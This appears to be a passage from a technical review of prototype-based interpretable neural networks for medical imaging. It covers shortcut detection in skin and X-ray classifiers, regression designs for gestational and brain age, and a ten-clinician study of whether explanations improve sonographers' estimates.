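In *Interpreting and Correcting Medical Image Classification with PIP-Net* (2023), Nauta, Hegeman and colleagues used prototypes to look for such shortcuts. They trained PIP-Net on public collections of skin lesion images (ISIC) and bone X-rays (MURA), and on hip and ankle X-rays from a Dutch hospital group. Each task was a yes-or-no question, such as whether a bone was fractured.

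| Images | Accuracy | Prototypes in use | Prototypes found per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 94.1% | 119 | 13.8 |
| Bone X-rays, several body parts | 82.1% | 75 | 7.6 |
| Hip X-rays | 94.0% | 99 | 7.4 |
| Ankle X-rays | 77.3% | 29 | 2.5 |

The skin result is less impressive than it looks, because calling every lesion benign would be correct 88% of the time. PIP-Net recognised 97.7% of the benign lesions but only 67.0% of the malignant ones.

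Skin lesions were also the only task with a comparison to a plain network. Nauta and colleagues describe PIP-Net's performance as comparable, and report a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.75 for the plain network. They use "sensitivity" for PIP-Net's accuracy on benign lesions, the reverse of normal medical usage, and it isn't clear which convention the plain network's figures follow. Under either convention, the plain network recognised more of the malignant lesions and fewer of the benign ones than PIP-Net did.

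The skin collection has a known flaw in that half of the benign images, but none of the malignant ones, contain a coloured patch used to calibrate colours. Nauta and colleagues found that 43 of PIP-Net's prototypes overlapped with these patches. To test whether the network relied on the patches, they pasted some into images of malignant lesions. They then set the weights of the patch prototypes to 0, without retraining, and ran the tests again.

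| Test images | Correct, original network | Correct, patch prototypes off |
|---|---|---|
| All | 94.1% | 93.5% |
| Malignant | 67.0% | 69.3% |
| Malignant, with a pasted patch | 9.1% | 65.7% |
| Benign, with a real patch | 100.0% | 99.9% |

A coloured patch made the original network classify most cancers as benign. Switching off the prototypes nearly removed this effect and lowered overall accuracy by 0.6 percentage points. The remaining gap between 69.3% and 65.7% suggests that the patches still had a small influence, either through other prototypes or because they covered part of the image.

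The researchers already knew about the patches and had masks marking their locations. They note that someone could also have found the patch prototypes by looking through all 119. Inspection did reveal an unexpected shortcut in the hip X-rays. Of the 42 prototypes that counted towards a fracture, 20 responded only to a view that emergency room staff take when a patient can't move. Immobile patients often have a broken hip, so the view itself predicts a fracture.

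Switching off these prototypes left the network with no evidence for either answer in about half of the images with that view, so it gave both a score of 0. This is safer than a diagnosis based on the type of X-ray, but it leaves many of the patients most likely to have a fracture without an answer. Unlike the skin network, the hip network often hadn't learned other useful prototypes it could use instead.

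The prototypes also revealed errors in the data. One ankle prototype showed plaster casts and splints, which come from follow-up X-rays that the researchers had meant to exclude. In the bone collection, a prototype for metal parts matched a hand X-ray labeled "normal", although the metal meant it should have been labeled "abnormal". Most of the main prototypes for "abnormal" in that collection showed plates, screws and artificial joints, which fit the label but would not help find a fresh fracture.

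A trauma surgeon helped compare the hip and ankle prototypes with medical knowledge. The ankle network's most frequent prototype consistently located Weber B fractures, a common type of outer ankle fracture, although the training labels indicated only whether there was a fracture. Another prototype marked the tip of the inner ankle bone, where fractures are also common. A few prototypes with low weights showed soft tissue with no obvious relevance.

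The hip network's most important prototype was harder to explain. It matched the hip joint, although the fracture was often slightly lower. Nauta and colleagues suggest that it may have responded to arthritis or bone loss, which become more common with age, as hip fractures do. The prototype would then indicate a plausible risk factor but be poor evidence of a fracture in a particular patient.

They conclude that the prototypes are generally coherent, but they judged this by eye and did not count how many were relevant or pure. Visual inspection would also miss invisible shortcuts, such as traces of image compression.

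### Volumes, videos and endoscopy

MProtoNet, by Wei, Tam and Tang, classifies brain tumours in three-dimensional MRI scans. It adds an attention map that narrows the area each prototype responds to. The tumour labels help train this map directly, so no one has to outline the tumours. *PIPNet3D* (2024) adapts PIP-Net to MRI scans for detecting Alzheimer's disease.

Doctors diagnose aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the valve between the heart and the main artery, partly by looking in ultrasound videos for stiff valve flaps that don't open fully. ProtoASNet's prototypes cover several video frames as well as an area of the image, so a prototype can represent this restricted movement. A clinician can compare the prototype's short clip with the matching clip from the patient's video.

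*From Image Latent Space to Fuzzy Rules* (Vasilakakis and Iakovidis, 2026) built prototypes for endoscopy by grouping the features of a trained network. Its accuracy was close to that of standard classifiers that used the same features.

### Checking a doctor's correction

Some networks let a doctor draw a box to show where a finding is. If the doctor is mistaken, the network may repeat the error. *GRAPE* (Khanbayov, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) adds a check before the network uses the box. It calculates the average similarity between the area inside the box and each finding's prototypes, and warns the doctor if another finding's average exceeds that of the claimed finding by more than 0.05.

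Suppose a doctor boxes an area and labels it "nodule". If the average similarity is 0.31 for nodules and 0.42 for fluid around the lungs, the difference is 0.11 and GRAPE gives a warning. The check caught 85% of simulated errors at a favourable setting, but far fewer when the researchers limited false alarms to a clinically realistic level.

How reliable a warning is depends on the prototypes behind it. Khanbayov and colleagues tested the prototypes on TBX11K, a set of chest X-rays from healthy people, patients with tuberculosis and patients with other illnesses. They measured classification with the F1 score, averaged over the three classes. For each class, this score combines the share of cases the network finds with the share of its predictions for that class that are correct. They measured localisation by how often the best match fell inside a box around a tuberculosis lesion.

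| Network | Average F1 | Best match inside the box |
|---|---|---|
| Plain ResNet-50 | 0.993 | – |
| PIP-Net | 0.964 | 5.3% |
| GRAPE, trained in stages | 0.845 | 11.7% |
| GRAPE, trained all at once | 0.990 | 9.1% |

GRAPE located lesions about twice as often as PIP-Net, but still missed them nearly nine times out of ten. A disagreement between GRAPE and the doctor could therefore often be GRAPE's mistake. PIP-Net's high F1 score also fits the explanation for its failure on CheXpert, since each image in TBX11K belongs to only one class.

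GRAPE builds on an earlier prototype-based network that scored 0.706. Most of GRAPE's gain came from replacing the final weighted sum with a more flexible calculation, and the improvement was mainly in recognising healthy people and those with other illnesses. Its F1 score for active tuberculosis was about the same as the earlier network's. The flexible calculation also makes the explanation harder to follow, because a clinician can no longer add up the prototypes' points to get the class score.

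GRAPE can also add a new finding from a text description and one labelled image. The researchers tested only whether it could then locate the finding. For fluid around the lungs, GRAPE with a single example matched the low hit rate of full training in one run but not in another.

### How the studies compare

The table summarises the main studies. "Existing annotations" means that experts had marked the images for the dataset but did not assess the network.

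| Study | Task and data | Accuracy against a plain network | Test of prototype quality | Expert involvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathak and colleagues | Breast cancer, three public collections | AUROC between 0.05 lower and 0.02 higher | Relevance, purity, uniqueness, coverage and overlap | Existing annotations |
| Kim and colleagues | 14 chest diseases, NIH | AUROC of 0.820, with no matched plain network | Example pictures | Existing annotations |
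| Wienholt and colleagues | 14 chest labels, CheXpert | ProtoPNet 0.502, plain network 0.911; PIP-Net failed on 12 labels | None for the prototype networks | Existing annotations |
| Nauta and colleagues | Skin lesions and bone X-rays, two public and two hospital collections | Compared for skin only: fewer malignant and more benign lesions recognised | Visual inspection and tests of shortcuts | A trauma surgeon, for hips and ankles |
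| Khanbayov and colleagues | Tuberculosis, TBX11K | F1 of 0.845 to 0.990, plain network 0.993 | Best match inside the lesion's box | Existing annotations and simulated errors |

Prototype-based networks often score within a few points of a plain network when the training suits the task. The quality of the prototypes is much less certain. In the two studies that counted matches, most prototypes, or most best matches, missed the lesion. The more favourable accounts rely on selected pictures or visual inspection. The counts come from mammograms and tuberculosis X-rays, where lesions can be small, so prototypes may do better on fractures or enlarged hearts.

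All five studies took the test images for their main experiments from the same collection as the training images. Pathak and colleagues used three collections but trained and tested on each separately. Wienholt and colleagues call their test set external, but its images come from CheXpert's own validation and test sets. IAIA-BL is the exception among the medical networks described so far. It was also tested on images from other institutions, where it recognised mass margins much less well.

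Such tests can hide shortcuts like the coloured patches in the skin collection. A hospital that used these patches for all its patients and relied on PIP-Net could have missed most malignant lesions.

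## Estimating a measurement instead of a class

The medical networks described so far sort images into classes, but gestational age, like the severity of many diseases, is a measurement. A developer could train a ProtoPNet to estimate age by treating each week of pregnancy as a class, but the training would push images away from the prototypes of adjacent weeks, even though fetuses a week apart look similar.

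Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the correct class, so it ignores how far off a wrong answer is. Suppose a fetus is 20 weeks old and two networks each give week 20 a probability of 50%. The first network gives the remaining 50% to week 21, and the second gives it to week 30. Both get a penalty of 0.69, although an error of ten weeks is much worse than an error of one. Hesse and Namburete (2022) raise the same objection in *INSightR-Net* for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that doctors grade from 0 (healthy) to 4 (most severe). If the true grade is 1, a classifier's penalty treats 2 and 4 as equally wrong.

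ProtoPNet also assumes that each class has its own distinctive parts. If each week of gestation is a class, the separation term penalises the network for placing latent patches of a 20-week scan close to the prototypes for week 21, even though fetal heads look almost the same at both ages.

### Cutting the range into bins

Nicolson and colleagues kept the classifier but loosened these assumptions. They divided the range from 13 to 42 weeks into 13 bins. Eleven cover two weeks each, while the first (13 to 16 weeks) and the last (38 to 42) are wider because there were fewer scans at the extremes. The network has a ResNet-18 backbone, a 7 by 7 grid and 65 prototypes, five per bin. The 106,505 images came from 3,733 women in INTERGROWTH-21st, a study of healthy pregnancies in eight countries.

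Nicolson (2024), in *Towards useful interpretability for medical imaging*, lists the changes that free each prototype from a single class:

- The training penalty has no separation term.
- The cluster term can pull an image towards a prototype from any bin, and the penalty on the last layer applies to all its weights.
- The last-layer weights start at random values between 0 and 1, whatever the class.

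In the trained network, many prototypes add to the scores of several adjacent bins, so a match that supports 20 to 22 weeks tends to support 22 to 24 weeks too. The scores therefore partly reflect the order of the bins, although the cross-entropy loss does not depend on that order.

Sorting ages into bins limits precision. If the estimate is the middle of a two-week bin and the true ages are spread evenly, even a perfect classifier has an MAE of 3.5 days, or 7 days in the four-week bin at the end. The network had an MAE of 6.84 days on held-out INTERGROWTH-21st scans and 7.66 days on INTERBIO-21st, a related study that includes women at high risk of restricted fetal growth. Performance dropped much less than IAIA-BL's did on mammograms from other institutions. The 9.4 days given earlier comes from the 65 INTERBIO-21st images in the reader study, which happened to be harder than the rest.

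*Machine learning for accurate estimation of fetal gestational age* gives a margin of error of two weeks or more in either direction for ordinary ultrasound dating late in pregnancy. A two-week bin loses little precision by that standard, but its width matters more early in the range, where ordinary measurements are more accurate.

### Choosing which matches to show

Once any prototype can count for any bin, the last layer has 845 weights, and all 65 prototypes can affect every score. Nicolson and colleagues reduced the number of weights by pruning, which here means removing weak connections, not background prototypes. *Clinically Validating Explanations for Fetal Brain Ultrasound* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2022) gives the rule. The program sets every weight below a threshold to 0, including any negative weight. It then deletes prototypes left with no connections and retrains the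 remaining weights for 15 epochs.

In the supplement to the 2025 study, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.20 did not change the MAE but cut the average number of prototypes affecting each bin from 65 to 7.5. Above 0.20, the error began to grow. Nicolson and colleagues nevertheless chose 0.25, which left 34 prototypes in the network.

Nicolson and colleagues chose the higher threshold partly because of what clinicians would see. The display has room for only a few matches, so it shows the four that contribute most to the predicted bin's score. They considered four a reasonable balance between completeness and overload. At a threshold of 0.25, these four made up 78.5% of the score on average, compared with 43.1% in the unpruned network. The figures in the main paper are 80% and 42%.

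Most of the simplification therefore did not reduce accuracy, which fits Rudin's view that interpretability and accuracy need not conflict. The last step reduced accuracy slightly but made the display more complete.

Each row shows one match, with a heat map and box on the training scan followed by a heat map and box on the new scan. The match with the largest contribution is at the top.

### Averaging the values attached to prototypes

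INSightR-Net needs no bins. Each prototype has a number as its label, and the prediction is the weighted mean of these labels:

estimate = (w_1 × l_1 + w_2 × l_2 + … + w_m × l_m) / (w_1 + w_2 + … + w_m),

where m is the number of prototypes, l_j is the label of prototype j, and w_j is its similarity score multiplied by a learned importance. No weight can be negative.

Suppose a fetal scan matches prototypes labelled 20, 22 and 30 weeks, with weights of 5, 4 and 1. The estimate is the weighted average, (100 + 88 + 30) / 10 = 21.8 weeks. Training penalises the squared error, so a ten-week error counts a hundred times as much as a one-week error.

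Hesse and Namburete's retinopathy network has 50 prototypes. They spaced the prototype labels evenly from −0.9 to 4.9, slightly beyond the real grades, because a weighted mean of the labels cannot fall outside their range. The loss has no separation term, and its cluster term pulls each image towards the three closest prototypes whose labels are within half a grade of the image's grade.

They also replaced ProtoPNet's logarithm with

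similarity = 1 / (d² / d_max + ε),

where d_max is the largest possible value of d² and ε is a tiny constant. In the earlier worked example, squared distances of 0.01 and 0.1 gave scores of 4.61 and 2.40, a ratio of less than two to one. The new formula makes the ratio about ten to one, so the closest matches dominate. On average, 14.6 prototypes now made up 80% of the total weight, compared with 19.2 with the logarithm. That is still far more than a clinician could easily review. In the example that Hesse and Namburete illustrate, the top three prototypes carry only 33% of the weight.

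On 6,030 test photographs of retinas, INSightR-Net had a mean absolute error of 0.59 grades, the same as a plain ResNet-18. After their predictions were rounded, both networks gave the correct grade 52% of the time.

A prototype's label is a value used to calculate the prediction, but it is easy to mistake for the grade of the eye shown. Projection moves each prototype onto the nearest training patch but leaves its label unchanged, so a prototype labelled 3.4 may show an eye that a doctor graded 3, or possibly 2. A label can also fall outside the grading scale, as with −0.9.

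### Comparing whole scans

Hesse, Dinsdale and Namburete (2023), in *Prototype Learning for Explainable Brain Age Prediction*, found a more serious problem when they trained INSightR-Net to estimate age from brain images. The prototypes did not mark regions that change with age. A random selection from one trained network showed background and skull. The network's error on fetal scans was still only 3% higher than a plain ResNet-18's, so its accuracy did not reveal the problem.

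Their new network, ExPeRT, uses whole training scans as prototypes, because ageing changes the brain's structure gradually and a single patch may not capture the change. It has 100 prototypes with evenly spaced labels. Training makes the distance between a scan and a prototype match the difference between their ages:

loss = sum over prototypes of w_k × | s × d_k − |l_k − y| |,

where d_k is the distance to prototype k, l_k is its label, y is the true age, and s is a learned scale. The weight w_k is largest for prototypes close to the scan in age. If a fetus is 148 days old and a prototype's label is 150, the scaled distance should be 2. A distance of 5 would add 3 × w_k to the loss.

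This gives the distances a clear meaning but makes the explanation partly circular. ExPeRT learns to place scans of the same age close together, so "this scan is close to a 150-day scan" largely restates the estimate. The clinician still has to work out what the two scans have in common.

ExPeRT calculates the distance between an image and a prototype by matching their patches. A fetal scan is represented as a 5 by 5 grid, so ExPeRT computes 625 distances between the scan's 25 patches and the prototype's 25. It then uses optimal transport, a method for turning one distribution into another, to find the matching with the smallest total weighted distance. Every patch has the same total share to match, so several scan patches cannot all match fully to the same prototype patch.

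Take a scan with patches 1 and 2, and a prototype with patches A and B:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Patch 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Patch 2 | 1.5 | 6 |

Both scan patches are closest to A. Matching patch 1 with A leaves B for patch 2, for an average distance of (1 + 6) / 2 = 3.5. Matching patch 1 with B and patch 2 with A gives (2 + 1.5) / 2 = 1.75, so the program uses that arrangement. In practice, a smoothing term lets the program match one patch partially with several others.

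In fetal scans, shadows from the skull usually leave only one half of the brain clearly visible, and this half may be on opposite sides in the scan and the prototype. Hesse and colleagues therefore added a loss that compares each training image with its mirror image and trains the network to match anatomy instead of position. ExPeRT then matched the visible halves to each other throughout the test set, whereas without the loss it matched patches by position even when the visible halves were on opposite sides.

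The patch matches show which areas correspond, but not which ones matter for age. Every patch has the same weight in the matching, whether it contains brain or background.

The final estimate is a weighted mean of the labels of only the prototypes within a scaled distance of 3. The prototype labels for fetal scans are about 1.2 days apart, so about five prototypes should fall within that distance if the distances are accurate. If none does, ExPeRT gives no estimate, which could warn a clinician that the scan is unusual. For the published results, however, Hesse and colleagues used the label of the nearest prototype in such cases.

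### Errors on brain scans

Hesse and colleagues tested the networks on 4,290 fetal ultrasound images from INTERGROWTH-21st and on MRI slices from 561 healthy adults aged 19 to 86. The table gives the mean absolute error (MAE). SFCN is a network designed to estimate brain age, and CORAL is a training method for ordered classes.

| Network | Type | Fetal ultrasound | Adult MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFCN | Bins | 4.14 days | 7.26 years |
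| ResNet-18 with CORAL | Ordered bins | 4.14 days | 5.89 years |
| SFCN | Direct estimate | 5.03 days | 6.17 years |
| ResNet-18 | Direct estimate | 4.10 days | 5.89 years |
| INSightR-Net | Weighted mean | 4.22 days | 6.43 years |
| ExPeRT | Weighted mean | 3.99 days | 5.57 years |

ExPeRT had the lowest error on both datasets, but on fetal scans its error was less than three hours lower than the plain ResNet-18's. Optimal transport contributed little to accuracy. A version that averaged all the patches before comparing images had errors of 4.08 days on the fetal scans and 5.80 years on the other dataset.

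Plain networks can also be at least as accurate with bins as with direct estimates. SFCN did better with bins on the fetal scans and worse on the MRI scans, while the two versions of ResNet-18 were almost equally accurate. But these bins were only one day or one year wide. With one-day bins and five prototypes per bin, the network of Nicolson and colleagues would need about 1,000 prototypes.

ExPeRT's 3.99 days is not directly comparable with that network's 6.84 days. The ExPeRT scans covered only weeks 14 to 31, leaving out the last part of pregnancy, when age is hardest to estimate. Hesse and colleagues also selected images of sufficient quality and aligned them. But they rescaled every fetal brain to the same average size, so the network could not simply use head size.

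### Counts and grades

A weighted mean works less well for counts. In *CountXplain*, Mohammed, Tavanapong and colleagues (2025) trained ExPeRT to count cells in microscope images. On a dataset averaging 34 cells per image, its MAE was 4.63 cells, compared with 2.61 for an ordinary counting network. On another, averaging 141 cells, the errors were 37.24 and 3.49. They attribute the failure to the labels, since a few labelled prototypes can't cover counts that run from zero into the hundreds or thousands. ExPeRT was at a disadvantage in this test because it had only six or eight prototypes instead of 100.

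CountXplain's prototypes represent either cells or background and have no numerical labels. The network estimates the density of cells at each location by adding up the weighted similarity scores, then sums the densities over the image to get the count. CountXplain's errors were 2.59 and 3.42 cells, about the same as the ordinary network's.

For disease grades, *Look at What Matters* (2026) combines a sum with ordered thresholds. Its network finds 14 kinds of lesion pattern in a retina and adds their weighted presence scores into one severity score z. The probability that the grade is above r is

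P(grade > r) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(z − θ_r))),

where θ_r is the threshold for grade r. If z is 5 and the thresholds are 2, 4, 6 and 8, grade 2 gets a probability of 46%, grades 1 and 3 get 22% each, and grades 0 and 4 get 5% each. The calculation respects the order of the grades, and every lesion pattern's contribution stays visible. This suits diseases in which more damage means a higher grade, but a fetal brain does not age by accumulating lesions.

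### What each format tells a clinician

The width of the range in an answer such as "20 to 22 weeks" is fixed in advance and does not depend on how certain the network is, so the range is not a margin of error. The MAE would be close to 3.5 days if the true age always lay within the predicted bin, but it is 6.84 days, so the true age must often lie outside it. A weighted mean gives a single number, such as 21.8 weeks, which can look more precise than it is.

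A mean can also hide disagreement between prototypes. If prototypes labelled 18 and 34 weeks have equal weight, the estimate is 26 weeks, which neither prototype supports. A network with bins could show two separate peaks if the display includes the probabilities of all the bins. ExPeRT reduces the problem by ignoring distant prototypes.

The evidence left out of the display has different effects in the two formats. Suppose the predicted bin scores 10.0 and its neighbour scores 9.5. The four matches on the screen account for 8.0 of the predicted bin's points, and the other 2.0 are hidden. The hidden points are four times the gap between the bins, so they could have determined which bin was predicted, and the clinician cannot tell whether they did. The 80% share shown is also an average, so the display is less complete for some scans.

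Showing every match for the predicted bin would not fully solve this, because neighbouring bins share prototypes. If a prototype has a weight of 0.9 for one bin and 0.8 for the next, the same resemblance supports both bins. The choice between them then depends on small differences in the weights, which the pictures do not show.

With a weighted mean, a clinician can at least check whether the hidden part matters. If the displayed 80% of the weight averages 22 weeks and the hidden 20% averages 32, the estimate is 0.8 × 22 + 0.2 × 32 = 24 weeks. The clinician can tell from the two-week difference between the displayed average and the estimate that the display leaves out something important. To make this check, the clinician needs to see the labels and weights as well as the pictures.

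The weighted mean also makes it clearer why a scan of a different gestational age appears in the explanation, since a 30-week prototype visibly pulls the estimate towards 30 weeks. With bins, a prototype from a 30-week scan can raise the score for the 20-to-22-week bin if the last layer has learned such a weight. One clinician who used the gestational-age network wrote that they could not understand why some explanations came from completely different gestations.

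## The gestational age study with ten clinicians

Nicolson and colleagues first tested their gestational-age network with one clinician in a 2022 pilot study. Using only the images, 64 in total, the clinician misjudged the age by an average of 23.3 days. The average error fell to 9.2 days when the clinician also saw the network's predictions, and by another 0.8 days when explanations were added.

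One person's results could not show how other clinicians would respond. The researchers also hadn't yet pruned the network, so the display left out more of the evidence than it did in the later study. They planned to repeat the study with 30 sonographers, the specialists who perform ultrasound scans. The full study, published in November 2025, had ten participants: nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar (a doctor in specialist training).

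### Three stages with the same scans

All ten participants worked in the UK. Seven performed obstetric scans daily, and seven had at least six years' experience of fetal ultrasound. Each of them estimated gestational age from the same 65 images of fetal heads, spread almost evenly from 13 to 42 weeks. Nicolson and colleagues ran the study online in three stages, at least 24 hours apart:

1. Participants saw only the image.
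2. They saw the image and the network's estimated age range.
3. They saw the image, the same estimate and the four matches that contributed most to it, with heat maps and boxes.

In every stage, participants estimated the gestational age and rated their confidence in the estimate from 1 to 5. In the first stage, they also marked the regions they found most useful and chose features from a list that included the shape of the skull, shadowing and the appearance of the brain. They used an average of 2.8 features per image.

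Before the third stage, written instructions and a video explained how to read the matches. The researchers deliberately did not tell participants how to use them in their estimates.

To estimate gestational age, sonographers normally measure structures such as the circumference of the head and compare the results with a growth chart. In this study they had to judge age by eye, which they are not trained to do. According to Nicolson, measurements were left out partly because the images were screenshots from scans in which the sonographer could zoom freely, so their scale was unknown. The researchers also wanted to test the network as an aid in settings where no one takes measurements.

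### How the study measured reliance

The researchers expected explanations to increase trust, trust to increase reliance, and reliance to improve the estimates. They treated trust as an attitude and measured it with a questionnaire. Reliance is a behaviour, so they measured it from the estimates.

Their simplest measure is agreement, the share of a participant's estimates that fall within the network's range. A second measure, weight of advice, shows how far someone moves towards the network's estimate:

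weight of advice = (first estimate − final estimate) / (first estimate − model's estimate).

The first estimate is the unaided one from stage 1. A value of 0 means that the participant kept the first estimate, and 1 means that they adopted the model's. A negative value means that they moved away from the model's estimate, and a value above 1 means that they moved past it. The researchers left out cases in which the first estimate was less than a week from the model's, because the two already agreed.

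Suppose a fetus is 210 days old. A sonographer first estimates 180 days, the model estimates 203, and the sonographer then changes the estimate to 195. The weight of advice is (180 − 195) / (180 − 203) = 0.65, so the sonographer moved about two-thirds of the way toward the model's estimate.

Weight of advice does not show whether moving was a good idea. Nicolson and colleagues therefore also sorted each estimate into one of three kinds of reliance, by comparing the model's error with the error of the participant's first estimate:

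| | Model closer to the truth than the first estimate | Model no closer |
|---|---|---|
| Participant moved closer to the model | Appropriate reliance | Over-reliance |
| Participant did not move closer | Under-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

In the example, the first estimate was 30 days off and the model's was 7 days off, so the sonographer's move toward the model's estimate was appropriate reliance. Staying at 180 days would have been under-reliance. If the model had estimated 170 days, its error would have been 40 days, and moving from 180 to 175 would have been over-reliance.

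These definitions don't require deciding how small an error must be for an estimate to count as correct. But because they classify the decision to move rather than the final estimate, a move can count as over-reliance even when it makes the estimate more accurate. If the true age in the example were 190 days, the model's error would be 13 days and the sonographer's initial error would be 10. A sonographer who moved from 180 to 190 days would then have the correct age, but the move would count as over-reliance.

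The definitions also make no exception for first estimates that are already close to the model's. If the truth is 210 days, the sonographer's first estimate is 206 and the model's is 208, a sonographer who stays at 206 counts as under-relying. More than a third of the unaided estimates already fell within the network's range, so some of the reported under-reliance may be harmless in this way.

### Predictions helped more than explanations

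The table shows the averages over the ten participants. The last column gives the p-value for the change between stages 2 and 3, which is the probability of a difference at least that large if the explanations had no effect.

| | Image only | With estimate | With estimate and explanations | p, last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE (days) | 23.5 | 15.7 | 14.3 | 0.6 |
| Agreement with the model | 35% | 70% | 73% | 0.77 |
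| Weight of advice | – | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Appropriate reliance | – | 65.8% | 69.2% | 0.3 |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 | 0.014 |
| "I trust the algorithm" (1 to 5) | – | 3.30 | 3.00 | 0.45 |
| "I distrust the algorithm" (1 to 5) | – | 2.50 | 3.10 | 0.084 |
| Seconds per image | – | 17.2 | 19.6 | 0.66 |

Even without help, the participants did much better than guessing. Someone who always answered 27.5 weeks, the middle of the range, would have been off by about 51 days on average. Seeing the network's estimates cut the participants' error by a third, a significant improvement (p = 0.008). Adding the explanations reduced it by a further 1.4 days, which was not significant.

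The network alone had an MAE of 9.4 days on these images, so the participants would have done better by copying it every time. But its errors had a standard deviation of 14.4 days, which is larger than the average error and means that most errors were small and a few were very large. An explanation would be most valuable on those few scans, if it helped the clinician see that the match was poor.

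Participants ignored a better estimate from the model (under-reliance) more often than they accepted a worse one (over-reliance). According to Nicolson, they under-relied on the model for 22% of the images in stage 2 and over-relied on it for 12%. With explanations, the figures were 20% and 10%. The explanations therefore did not lead participants to accept worse advice more often, which is a common worry about explanations.

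### Confidence and time

Confidence rose significantly at both steps, but the second rise was only 0.06 points on a five-point scale. The p-values are also too low. With ten pairs of averages, the test the researchers used cannot give a p-value below about 0.002, yet they report one far below 0.001 for the first rise. They must have treated the ratings of individual images as independent observations, although ratings from the same person tend to be alike.

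The participants who found the explanations helpful gave more ratings of 2 and 4 in the third stage, and fewer of 3. Nicolson and colleagues suggest that this group used the explanations to calibrate their confidence, becoming surer of some estimates and less sure of others. This would be useful only if the estimates they felt surer of were also more accurate, and the paper does not compare confidence with accuracy.

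The researchers conclude that explanations did not slow participants down, since the extra 2.4 seconds per image was not significant. But the display had four rows of four pictures, and few people could study all 16 in 2.4 seconds. Participants may have saved time elsewhere because they were seeing the scans for the third time, or they may have only glanced at the explanations.

### Trust moved in two directions

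Nicolson wrote in the thesis that the explanations reduced trust in the model, but the later paper reports more cautiously that they had no significant effect on trust. Answers to the trust questionnaire shifted an average of 0.3 points towards less trust, but the change was not significant for any single statement.

The average hides a split. Four participants found the explanations helpful and six did not. Nicolson and colleagues give the average answers of each group in their supplement:

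| Statement (1 to 5) | Six who did not find them helpful: stage 2 → stage 3 | Four who did: stage 2 → stage 3 |
|---|---|---|
| "I trust the algorithm" | 3.50 → 2.83 | 3.00 → 3.25 |
| "I distrust the algorithm" | 2.17 → 3.33 | 3.00 → 2.75 |
| The algorithm's estimates were accurate | 4.17 → 2.83 | 3.25 → 3.50 |
| The algorithm's estimate helped my decisions | 4.17 → 3.00 | 3.50 → 3.75 |

The estimates were identical in the two stages, yet the group of six rated them as much less accurate after seeing the explanations. The explanations may have shown these clinicians reasoning they found implausible. However, the comparison exaggerates the split because the researchers formed the groups from answers to the same final questionnaire. A clinician annoyed by the third stage would probably have given low ratings to both the explanations and the algorithm.

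Participants' agreement that they would be comfortable using machine learning for gestational age in their own practice also fell, from 4.30 to 3.50 (p = 0.046). It fell more among the four who found the explanations helpful (from 4.50 to 3.00) than among the other six (from 4.17 to 3.83).

It is unclear what caused this fall. According to the paper, the first answer was given at the beginning of the study, in which case any of the three stages could have caused the fall. But the supplement labels an answer with the same average as given after stage 2. If that label is correct, the whole fall happened during the stage with explanations.

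### What the participants wrote

After the third stage, the researchers asked each participant how the explanations had influenced their decisions. The table shows each answer next to the change in that participant's MAE from stage 2 to stage 3, where a negative number is an improvement. The participant numbers, 0 to 9, match those in the paper.

| Participant | Change (days) | Comment |
|---|---|---|
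| 0 | −7.1 | Saw which area the model used, which "improved my level of trust and understanding" |
| 1 | −7.1 | Was shown where to look, though the model was sometimes "completely off" |
| 2 | −5.9 | Would feel more confident scanning in real time and measuring the cerebellum |
| 3 | −2.8 | Felt little influence, and could not see why some matches came from very different ages |
| 4 | −1.1 | "Helped in estimation" |
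| 5 | −0.2 | Found them very confusing, with heat maps and boxes often unrelated to the test image |
| 6 | +0.4 | Did not find them very useful, and would accept proven accuracy as explanation enough |
| 7 | +1.2 | Could not make clear sense of them and relied on their own skill |
| 8 | +4.4 | Lost interest in the model's view and did not reveal its predictions |
| 9 | +4.6 | Found it interesting to see how the AI reached its answer |

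The participants' comments match their results only loosely. Participant 9 wrote approvingly but got worse by more than anyone else, and Participant 3 improved despite being puzzled. Participant 2 improved by 5.9 days, but their comment is hardly about the explanations, so it isn't evidence that the explanations caused the improvement.

Each participant's rate of agreement with the model explains more. Participant 0 agreed with it on 49% of the images in stage 2 and 98% in stage 3, and is the clearest case of someone the explanations may have persuaded. Participants 4 and 6 agreed with the model on every image in both stages, so the explanations could only have moved their answers within a two-week range, which accounts for their small changes.

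Participant 8's agreement fell from 97% to 69%. The comment suggests that this person stopped looking at the predictions for some scans. If so, the extra error came partly from ignoring advice that had greatly helped the average participant in stage 2. A display that discourages clinicians from reading a useful estimate has a different problem from one that misleads them about a scan.

Participant 5 found the boxes confusing because they sometimes marked the back of the head and sometimes the frontal bone, although the test image was not in the same position. Other boxes marked a part of the skull where artefacts make it impossible to analyse anything by eye. The participant could not tell whether the network had used those areas or its drawing method had put the boxes in the wrong place, as happens in other prototypical-part networks.

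### The ten changes as paired data

Nicolson and colleagues compared the errors in stages 2 and 3 with an independent t-test, which treats the two sets of results as if they came from different people. Because the same ten clinicians took part in both stages, a paired analysis suits the data better. It uses only each clinician's change between stages, which removes lasting differences in skill between clinicians. The figures below are calculated from the ten published changes, and the researchers did not report them.

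Six participants improved and four got worse. The mean change was −1.4 days, with a standard deviation of 4.3 days. Dividing 4.3 by the square root of 10 gives a standard error of about 1.4 days. For ten people, the 95% confidence interval extends 2.26 standard errors either side of the mean, from about −4.5 to +1.7 days. The p-value is about 0.35.

The interval is narrower than the one from the independent comparison, which would run from roughly −6.6 to +3.8 days, but it still includes zero. The paired analysis therefore supports the paper's conclusion that the study did not find a significant average benefit. It doesn't rule out a benefit, because the data are compatible with anything from an average improvement of four days to a worsening of one and a half.

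The study was too small to settle the question. If changes vary this much between clinicians, a study with ten participants has an 80% chance of detecting an average change of about 4.3 days, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. With the 30 sonographers originally planned, the study would have had the same chance of detecting a change of about 2.3 days. Detecting a change of 1.4 days that reliably would take about 80 participants.

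The claim that explanations made some clinicians worse is also uncertain, because each person's change is the difference between two averages over 65 images, and people do not always give the same answers twice. The unaided errors had a standard deviation of 19.8 days, so the average of 65 such errors has a standard error of about 2.5 days. The change between stages is more precise than this suggests because both stages used the same images, but changes of a day or two could easily be noise. The changes of 4 to 7 days are more likely to be real, although they may have causes other than the explanations.

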